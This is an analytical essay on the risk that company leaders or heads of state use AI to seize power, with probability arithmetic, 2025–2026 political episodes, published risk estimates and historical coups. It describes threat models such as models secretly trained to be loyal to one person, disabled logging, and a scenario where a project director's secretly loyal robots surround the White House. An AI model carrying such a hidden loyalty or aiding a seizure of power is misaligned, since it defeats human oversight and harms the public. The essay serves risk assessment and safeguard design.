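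Suppose 90% of failed plotters go to prison. With a 10% chance of success, a plotter would have to value ruling 8.1 times as much as he feared prison before an attempt seemed worthwhile. With a 50% chance the figure falls to 0.9, and with a 90% chance it falls to 0.1. Doubling the punishment in the last case would raise the figure to 0.2. Better AI may therefore weaken the deterrent by making success more likely, even if the law and the judges stay the same.

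This applies to both executives and presidents, although few people weigh prison against power so precisely. It suggests that courts are most useful before an attempt, when they can still order a search or an arrest, but they can do this only if the preparations are illegal. A law against secretly training a model to favour one person, or against turning off the logging of an executive's AI use, would let prosecutors act while courts could still punish the person responsible.

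### How a president could pardon an executive

Even if the courts work, they may not deter an executive whom the president is willing to protect. A president can pardon any federal crime once it has been committed, even before a charge or trial, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. A president can't pardon a crime in advance, but could let an executive know that a pardon would follow.

Trump has pardoned business leaders after courts convicted them. In March 2025 he pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, who had been sentenced to four years in prison for fraud. That October he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain controls against money laundering. Trump has also pardoned or released people who used force to try to keep him in power. On his first day back in office, he granted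 clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol, including leaders whom juries had convicted of seditious conspiracy.

In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated the pardon as one of the president's core powers. Prosecutors might therefore be unable to charge a president for promising one to an accomplice, though Congress could still impeach him. In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in pardoned Park in December 2021. Eight months later, his successor, Yoon, pardoned Lee of Samsung, citing the needs of the economy.

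An American president can't pardon state crimes or cancel most civil suits. If an executive tampers with a model in California, a California prosecutor could charge him under state fraud or computer crime laws even if the president objects. State prosecutors might need evidence that only federal agencies hold, and they can't send soldiers to secure a data centre. But they don't work for the president, so they are among the few authorities who could still pursue an executive the president is protecting.

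## Allowing for executives who work with political leaders

A president could offer a company leader more than a pardon in return for help. Treating the two as separate candidates for seizing power hides the possibility of such a deal, in which each would provide what the other lacks. A frontier company has the models and the engineers who understand them, while a government has armed forces, the legal authority to command them, and legitimacy, the widespread belief that people ought to obey it.

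Suppose that seizing a country takes both an unrestricted model and control of the army. To use invented numbers, a chief executive acting alone might have a 50% chance of getting the model and a 2% chance of controlling the army, or a 1% chance of both. A president acting alone might have a 5% chance of getting the model and a 90% chance of controlling the army, or a 4.5% chance of both. If they worked together, they would have a 45% chance (50% × 90%). Even a 10% chance that they cooperate would therefore add 4.5 percentage points. An assessor who added up only the two separate risks would miss almost half of the total risk.

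The partners wouldn't need to agree on a plot. If the president asked a company to train its models to put his orders first, it might do so to win a large contract, without asking why he wanted this.

### What each side gains and risks

Besides replacing people who might refuse his orders, AI could help a ruler outmanoeuvre courts and legislators. Davidson told AXRP that this advantage would be large if the ruler could also deny powerful AI to his opponents. A company leader could supply the AI to the ruler and refuse to supply it to his opponents.

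Companies also have a lot to gain from political favour. In March 2025, Google asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that developers shouldn't be responsible when customers misuse their products, as Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported. This was ordinary lobbying, but a political leader planning a coup could offer a company the same concessions.

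| | Company leader | Political leader |
|---|---|---|
| Brings | Models, engineers and data centres | Legal authority, armed force and legitimacy |
| Gains | Contracts, permits, and protection from regulators and prosecutors | Advice, surveillance, and systems that obey when people might refuse |
| Risks | Losing control of his models, or going to prison if his partner falls | Relying on systems that secretly serve someone else |
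| Becomes dispensable when | The government can run and maintain the models without him | Officials and weapons follow the company's systems whatever he orders |

The last row makes such a partnership unstable. Suppose a partner has a share *s* of the power and could try to take all of it. He would succeed with probability *r* and lose everything if he failed. On average, he gains from betrayal if *r* is greater than *s*. Two equal partners are therefore safe from each other only while neither has more than a 50% chance of removing the other, and installing the systems may suddenly change those chances.

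The Pentagon can keep running an installed copy of Claude that Anthropic can't alter or switch off. A president with such a copy could discard the company's leader and keep using the model, though it would slowly become outdated. A leader who feared this betrayal might insist on supplying regular updates, or he might give the model a secret loyalty even if he had no wish to rule.

The Russian businessman Boris Berezovsky misjudged a partnership of this kind. He used his influence over the country's main television channel to help Vladimir Putin win the presidency in March 2000. By the end of the year, he had left Russia to avoid prosecutors, and he soon gave up his stake in the channel. Putin no longer needed him because the state could run a television channel itself.

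### Four relations and their signs

Most dealings between AI companies and governments are much more ordinary than this. An assessor can sort them into four relations:

| Relation | Signs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supplier | The government compares bids, publishes the main terms and can buy from someone else. The company has no special say over policy. |
| Favoured partner | The political leader personally promotes the company, speeds up its permits or spares it from rules. The company's leader offers money, praise or public support. |
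| Executive holding public office | Someone who runs or partly owns a company gains official access to records, staff or decisions and keeps his business interests. |
| Company directing policy | The company gets policies that elected leaders opposed, or officials can't reject its wishes without serious harm to the government. |

A company can have more than one of these relations at once, and the same facts may look different a year later. In August and September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed to offer their models to federal agencies for a dollar or less. This looks like ordinary supply because four sellers are competing, but a price so far below cost makes sense mainly if the seller expects the customer to find it hard to leave.

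### Musk inside the government

Elon Musk has gone through most of these relationships with one president, Donald Trump. He became a favoured partner by spending about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump. In January 2025, Trump gave him a temporary government post. Musk became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and contracts across the government and gained access to sensitive systems, including the Treasury's payment systems. He continued to run his companies, including xAI.

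Musk's authority was unclear. A White House official told a court in February that Musk had no formal power to make government decisions, but Trump told Congress two weeks later that Musk headed DOGE. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, argues that Musk did real damage to agencies people depend on but failed to slow government spending. An executive can therefore disrupt a government from inside without being able to direct it.

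Musk left the post at the end of May. On 5 June, after Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle then taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Trump signed the bill despite Musk's opposition, and by September 2026 Musk was back at the White House as a guest.

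So Musk lost his influence over policy within months, but the government still needed his rockets. He and groups he funded also spent more than $20 million on a judicial election in Wisconsin in April 2025, but their candidate lost by ten points. None of this depended on Grok, so the episode is evidence about the power of wealth and rockets, and only indirectly about the power of AI.

Other executives have held much less senior positions. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on technology. An assessor should check what such officers can see and approve, since even a modest position can give someone useful access.

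### Stargate and election money

On 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. Sam Altman stood beside him at the White House with Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Private investors were to provide the money, but Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the companies build the electricity supply they needed.

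This made OpenAI a favoured partner. Musk, who had just joined the administration, publicly claimed that the investors didn't have the money, and Trump dismissed the claim. Musk could not stop a project that helped his rival, even though he worked in the government. A president with several company leaders competing for his support doesn't have to depend on any of them.

Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

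These donors were trying to influence policy in opposite directions, which makes it harder for any one company to direct the result. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Such a large gift to a fund supporting the president fits favoured partnership better, whatever the couple hoped to get for it.

The Congress elected in November 2026 didn't share Trump's views on AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of a large Democratic victory. He adds that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if those rules slow AI down. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so the result doesn't show whether its spending was effective. But the result does suggest that the industry's money hasn't won over the public.

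### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks more like a company directing policy. Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner on 24 September 2026. He then consulted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives. Trump signed the finished text five days later. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's sources, who called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape it.

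Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Brockman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The single page describes four layers of protection:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
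- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets no penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

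The accord's top layer is weakest at Meta, whose leader, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. If an auditor found that Zuckerberg was misusing a model, the evidence would go to directors he can replace.

Still, Zuckerberg's authorship doesn't prove that Meta controls the president's policy. Trump already opposed regulation. Zuckerberg had argued to him in an August phone call against an independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Politico's reporting in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules and Amodei for government limits, and neither got them. Most likely, Trump let a favoured partner write something he was willing to sign. A rule that the president had opposed and then accepted under pressure would be stronger evidence of a company directing policy.

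The accord has since become more specific. On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders can now at least check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

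### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, government personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

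The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

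Michael is to build a system through which companies report break-ins and other problems to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). He also wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies. This most resembles a government supervising its suppliers, but the supervisors report to the president, who could use what they learn to punish a company that refuses him a favour.

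Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a standards body, which might also decide how companies report incidents. If the government adopted the companies' definition of a reportable incident, they would direct at least that part of policy. An assessor should compare the companies' definition with the government's once both exist, and check whether either covers an executive's misuse of a model.

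### Who depends on whom?

There is a strong case that executives have so far been the junior partners. A president can withdraw contracts, permits and favour, and can promote another company instead. The Pentagon dropped Claude, and Musk left the administration within five months, though he had spent more on the election than anyone else. Antitrust law gives the government further leverage. The accord's signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation may invite antitrust claims. Companies that want to agree on a slower pace therefore need some tolerance from the officials who enforce that law.

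Armed force matters even more. Davidson thinks current law might allow developers to build military robots that simply follow the president's instructions. Once those robots worked, a company leader who had helped build them might become as dispensable as Berezovsky.

The government may instead depend on the company, as it does with SpaceX. Trump had strong personal reasons to cancel Musk's contracts that summer, but the government needed the services. A company's AI could become just as hard to replace if agencies redesigned their work around it and dismissed the staff who used to do that work. Officials would then need the company to maintain the system and might need its engineers to tell them whether the system's advice was sound. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that leading companies were already calling for federal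 departments to integrate advanced models in letters to the administration in March 2025.

Company leaders also have the advantage of longer tenure. An American president can win only two elections, so he usually leaves within eight years, while a founder with enough shareholder votes can keep his post for decades. A founder could work with one president to install the systems and still run the company after that president leaves. The next president would inherit a dependence on those systems without having chosen it.

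An assessor can tell which case applies by asking whether the government could manage without a system for as long as it would take to replace it. If an agency could work by hand for a month and switch to another model in two weeks, the supplier has little power over it, but if switching would take a year, the supplier could cause a crisis by withdrawing. Agencies could test this by turning off their main supplier's models for a few days and seeing what stops working.

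The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the first case. The Pentagon was slow to give up Claude, but it had other companies to turn to, and Anthropic gained no control over policy from the delay. Dependence on one company's AI is a plausible future danger, but governments can still avoid it fairly easily.

### Telling oversight from capture

Much of this cooperation also has a benign explanation. Governments can't inspect a secret model unless the company that made it gives them access, and officials need help from its engineers to understand what they find. In August 2026, the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies can submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, and the framework protects their trade secrets in return (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

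The accord may also have moved the Trump administration towards supporting outside scrutiny of AI companies. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted many independent evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. When six companies publicly endorsed external audits, the president did too.

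Kinzinger suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. He was criticising Amodei's earlier proposal for mandatory evaluators, which might burden newcomers. A voluntary accord doesn't burden them in that way, but it could still serve the industry by making stricter rules seem unnecessary.

Four safeguards help to distinguish oversight from capture:

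| Safeguard | Why it helps | The accord and the testing framework by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | The government can drop a company that refuses inspection | Competing companies take part in both |
| Published terms | Outsiders can compare promises with conduct | The accord is public, but the framework has a classified threshold |
| Legislative access | The president's opponents see the same evidence as he does | The accord doesn't require any report to Congress |
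| Independent audit | Neither partner controls the findings | Companies must hire an external auditor but can choose their own |

The audits are also hard to compare. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with third-party audits and a "procurement gate", a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these measures depend on unstated prerequisites.

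Legislative access matters most if an executive and a president might be working together. An auditor who reports to the board and the White House could expose a chief executive who was deceiving the president, but not one who was helping him. Members of Congress from the other party have a strong reason to look for such a partnership, but to find it they need to see who uses the most capable models and on what terms.

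The new Congress might demand that access. Wiblin sees signs of broad support in both parties for whistleblower protections and for making companies report incidents to Congress. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. The president would therefore have a lot of influence over whether Congress could watch his own dealings with the companies, although Congress could attach the requirement to a spending or defence bill that he would find hard to veto.

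## Comparing company leaders with state actors in numbers

A president and a company leader might seize power together, or either might try it alone. Researchers have published several percentages comparing their positions, but these don't show which of the two is more likely to succeed. An assessor would want to know that when deciding whom to watch more closely.

### Different starting positions

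Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a company leader has exclusive access to the strongest models by default, while a head of state would have to interfere heavily in the company's work to get the same access. But the company leader must hide any loyalty to himself that he builds into military AI, whereas a president can openly demand that it obey him and fight his opponents over this in public.

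Davidson thinks a president could do this without brilliant advice from AI. In his example, the president argues that drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it, and he gets his way because he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing people who resist him. He may never have to shoot anyone. He ignores one check on his power after another, sends the robots to clear protesters, and dismisses officials who refuse his orders, until it is clear to everyone that nobody can stop him.

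The law might not stop a president either. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army. But its framers didn't foresee robot soldiers, and he isn't confident that its wording forbids a robot army that obeys only the president. Filan pointed out that the Supreme Court tends to give more weight to the text of a law than to what its drafters intended. A president could therefore have a respectable legal argument, as well as broad immunity for his official acts, at the stage when a company leader would have to rely on secrecy.

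Exclusive access would be less useful to a president without obedient weapons. Davidson expects that such a president would mainly use it for advice on getting them adopted. The president might instead build new weapons in automated factories, disguised as a military research project, but that would take far more powerful AI.

Davidson saw considerations on both sides and didn't say whether a company leader or a president was more likely to stage a coup. The answer depends largely on how hard it is to hide an AI's loyalty. If outside testers keep up with the companies, the president has the easier task. If one company gets far ahead of the testers, its leader's main handicap shrinks and his advantage in access grows.

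#### Generals and project directors

Forethought names military officials as a third group of likely plotters but doesn't rank the three. Officers already command troops, and a few may have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They could use those tools to take over an AI adviser that the rest of the armed forces consult, or misuse the procurement system to build a personal guard. But they don't control the training of models, and they can't claim the whole army's obedience as a president can. Davidson thinks the people who buy and set up the software for robot soldiers would have a better chance of changing the robots' loyalties than the admirals who command them.

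If a government took over AI development, the line between company leaders and state actors would blur. In another of Forethought's stories, the United States merges its frontier AI projects in 2030 and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run the merged project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House. He holds a government post but uses a company leader's methods, so an assessor who watched only private companies would miss someone like him.

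#### Rulers who have already removed most checks

The rulers of China and Russia face fewer obstacles than any of these people. Davidson thinks they have already completed at least half the steps in an executive coup, and he finds it "worryingly likely" that such rulers would push loyal AI into the rest of society. He admits that preventing this sometimes feels hopeless. He mainly suggests that other people who still have some power in those countries act before the ruler no longer needs them. He expects that refusing to sell models to such governments would only delay them, because China will develop its own powerful AI and could sell it to other autocracies.

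These rulers already govern, so their use of AI might look more like consolidation than a coup. They would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, as they still do now. If an assessor counts this as AI-enabled power concentration, state actors probably rank well above company leaders worldwide, but the order is much less clear in the United States.

The harm a coup could do matters as well as its likelihood, and a coup could do more harm abroad if it happened in the country with the best AI. Forethought warns that this country's leaders might eventually control the rest of the world. Davidson adds that competition between American companies would normally keep AI fairly cheap for foreign customers, but a dictator could make every company charge those customers as much as they could pay.

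### What the published percentages measure

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said any figure would be made up, but he wasn't confident enough to put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States below 1%. Later, on AXRP, he estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup there at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

He then explained roughly how he had arrived at it. He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that these executives will want somewhat more power. He is more doubtful that an executive would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty before the world had put safeguards in place, and that the plan would work. If each of these last two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Because the earlier steps aren't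 certain either, the total could be about 10%.

Davidson's 10% is supposed to cover every kind of AI-enabled coup in the United States, but both doubtful steps describe a company leader's plot. He noticed this while speaking and wondered whether to add the president's route and raise the figure, but he didn't settle on a new number. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

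He also gave 80,000 Hours a reason to expect no coup. Power is still widely distributed, and most people who hold it would lose from a coup, so they have the means and a motive to prevent one. His forecast therefore depends partly on whether people take warnings like his seriously.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2% to 20% is the spread of its team members' guesses, so it doesn't mean the team is confident that the true chance lies in that range. It covers only chief executives, and only futures in which AI itself doesn't take over. The team had in mind someone who effectively rules the world, perhaps from behind an elected government, rather than a coup in one country. The team thinks the American or Chinese head of state could also use AI to take over, but gives no separate figure for that.

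The team's figures of 2% to 20% assume that AI doesn't take over. The overall chance that a chief executive becomes dictator without an AI takeover is therefore those figures multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over. Davidson puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 10%, which would give 1.8% to 18%. A 50% chance of an AI takeover would give 1% to 10%.

The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover also affect each other. In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, one commenter argued that a successful human coup would be a sign that alignment was working, because AI able to take over a country would have handed power to the person who asked for it. If so, leaving out the futures in which AI takes over overstates how common human coups are across all futures.

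#### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts considered 24 risks, including "power centralization", which the survey defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful AI, leading to unfairly distributed benefits and greater inequality.

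The experts who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies added no further AI safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their average estimate fell to 11%. In a separate question, 23.5% of the whole panel named power centralisation among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

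Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A monopoly that cost its customers more than $100 billion might therefore qualify, even if no one seized a state.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it, but not which of them would seize power. For most risks, the experts gave the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to a group that combined governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey's definition of responsibility mixed a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, so a high score for developers could mean that the experts feared them or expected them to solve the problem. The scores also don't distinguish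 a chief executive from his company or a president from the regulators who might restrain him.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | An AI-enabled coup in the United States, by anyone | No deadline given | About 10% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | AI itself doesn't take over | 2% to 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation, whoever causes it | By late 2030, without new safeguards | 18.0% |
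| Saeri and colleagues | The same | By late 2030, with practical safeguards | 11% |

Subtracting one of these figures from another doesn't give a president's share of the risk. Ranking company leaders and presidents by risk would require separate estimates for each, made by the same people for the same country, period and kind of seizure. None of these sources provides such estimates.

### An example with invented numbers

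Someone who wanted to produce such estimates could split each candidate's path into three steps. He has to control AI with a decisive lead, decide to use it to seize power, and succeed. The numbers here are invented and only show how the calculation behaves:

| | Controls AI with a decisive lead | Tries to seize power if he does | Succeeds if he tries | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0.9% |
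| Head of state | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Company leader who is more willing to try | 30% | 40% | 30% | 3.6% |

The head of state has a better chance of controlling the leading AI because he can put pressure on whichever company wins the race, while any one company may lose it. With the first set of numbers, he is more than three times as dangerous as the company leader. But if the company leader's chance of trying rises from 10% to 40%, the company leader becomes more dangerous. The two are equally dangerous when that chance is one in three.

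No other single change to the company leader's numbers would put him ahead. Even if he were certain to get the lead, or certain to succeed once he tried, his total would only equal the president's 3%. The ranking therefore depends most on his willingness to try, which is the hardest of the three numbers for an outsider to judge. People who agree about everything measurable may still rank the two differently, depending on whether they trust company leaders or politicians more.

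The steps also influence one another. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups, finds that plotters are significantly more likely to try when they expect to succeed. Suppose better AI doubles the company leader's chance of success to 60%, and this makes him twice as likely to try. His total is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 3.6%, so he again overtakes the president. Updating only the chance of success would give 1.8% and leave him below the president.

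The comparison also depends on how many people each row covers, and the first row covers one company leader. If three rivals each had a 30% chance of getting the decisive lead, and only one could get it, their combined risk would be 2.7%, almost as high as the president's. A country has one president at a time but might have several over twenty years. Adding up the rows still leaves out partnerships between executives and politicians.

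### What history says about each candidate

Heads of state have often seized more power than the law gave them. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year worldwide. It includes only rapid, illegal attacks by sitting leaders on the institutions that restrained them, so it would leave out the gradual removal of checks in a country such as Hungary. Coups by soldiers and other elites have been even more common. *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* (Jancuk, 2026) reports that self-coups succeed more often than traditional coups, which is plausible because the leader already controls much of the government.

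If the world had an average of 150 independent countries over Goldsmith's period, a self-coup happened in about 1.3% of them each year. At that rate, a country would have about a 13% chance of at least one in ten years, which is close to Davidson's 10% only by coincidence. The rate for the United States should be well below this, because established democracies have much stronger courts, legislatures and armies than the average country.

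#### The East India Company in Bengal

Private seizures of states are much rarer. The clearest large example is the East India Company's takeover of Bengal, then one of the richest parts of India. In June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's soldiers against the army of Bengal's ruler, the nawab, which had perhaps 50,000 men. Clive had made a deal with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside during the battle of Plassey. The Company then made Mir Jafar the new nawab, replaced him in 1760 and brought him back in 1763. In 1765, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, while the nawab kept his title and part of the administration.

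The case fits two of the routes Davidson and Kastner describe. A small force won because most of the opposing army held back, and the victors then ruled through a puppet who held the office. It also shows how quickly a puppet can become dispensable. But the Company was attacking a foreign state, it had its own troops, and the Royal Navy had helped it retake Calcutta a few months earlier. An American company leader who tried to take over the United States would face opposition from his own government.

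Davidson's example of a corporate coup is the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country. In Honduras in 1911, the banana trader Samuel Zemurray financed a revolt that helped Manuel Bonilla return to power, and Bonilla rewarded him with land and tax concessions. These companies mostly wanted favours from a friendly ruler and did not need to govern. Private forces have also threatened stronger states. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin led his Wagner mercenaries towards Moscow, but he called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

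#### Why the old rates may not last

Davidson doesn't know of any weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He suggests this is because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and most soldiers are committed to the law. Armies also buy from several companies, which would have to conspire with one another. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI supplier would not need to conspire with other companies. No company has been in that position, so the past rarity of corporate coups is weak evidence about how likely one would be there.

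The online essay *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview reduce the number of people a group needs to cause political disruption. That could help plotters of every kind, especially if rival companies and eventually open models catch up, as the essay predicts. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, and the spread of these models would also help defenders.

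These changes could make heads of state more dangerous too, since their plans have also depended on people who might refuse. The historical record is a good reason to take executive coups seriously even without advanced AI, but it doesn't show whether AI will raise a company leader's chances more than a president's. A company leader who starts with almost no chance could see a very large proportional increase and still be less likely than a president to seize power.

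### When nobody stages a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, thinks gradual changes could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. In December 2025, she told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that she worried about two such changes. AI could do most people's work, which would leave them unable to bargain or strike. It could also make events so hard to understand that people wouldn't notice how much power a few groups had gained. Either change would also make a deliberate power grab easier.

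Qureshi found it hard to believe that people in a democracy would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote. In her scenario, parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, so the candidates approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and the politician who promises the most generous state payments wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in, and shape what people believe.

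Hadshar's scenario could happen without anyone planning to rule the country. The three-step calculation would leave it out, because a candidate who never tries to seize power has a risk of zero. The Delphi study's definition of power centralisation fits the scenario better than Davidson's estimate does.

Her scenario depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. If AI never improved beyond its level when she spoke, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, as has happened before in history. She also admitted that she would worry more about powerful people deliberately pursuing control, which she thought would probably happen. Her objection is therefore a good reason to watch for gradual concentration as well, but it does little to justify ignoring individual leaders.

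Hadshar also pointed out that a safeguard against one candidate can help another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup harder, but officials could abuse the access it gives them. An audit for secret loyalties could remove a switch that a well-meaning company had hidden in its models to turn them off if a president used them to seize power. An assessor who ranked company leaders first and gave the government every power over them could make a corporate coup less likely but an executive coup more likely, without being able to tell whether the total risk had fallen.
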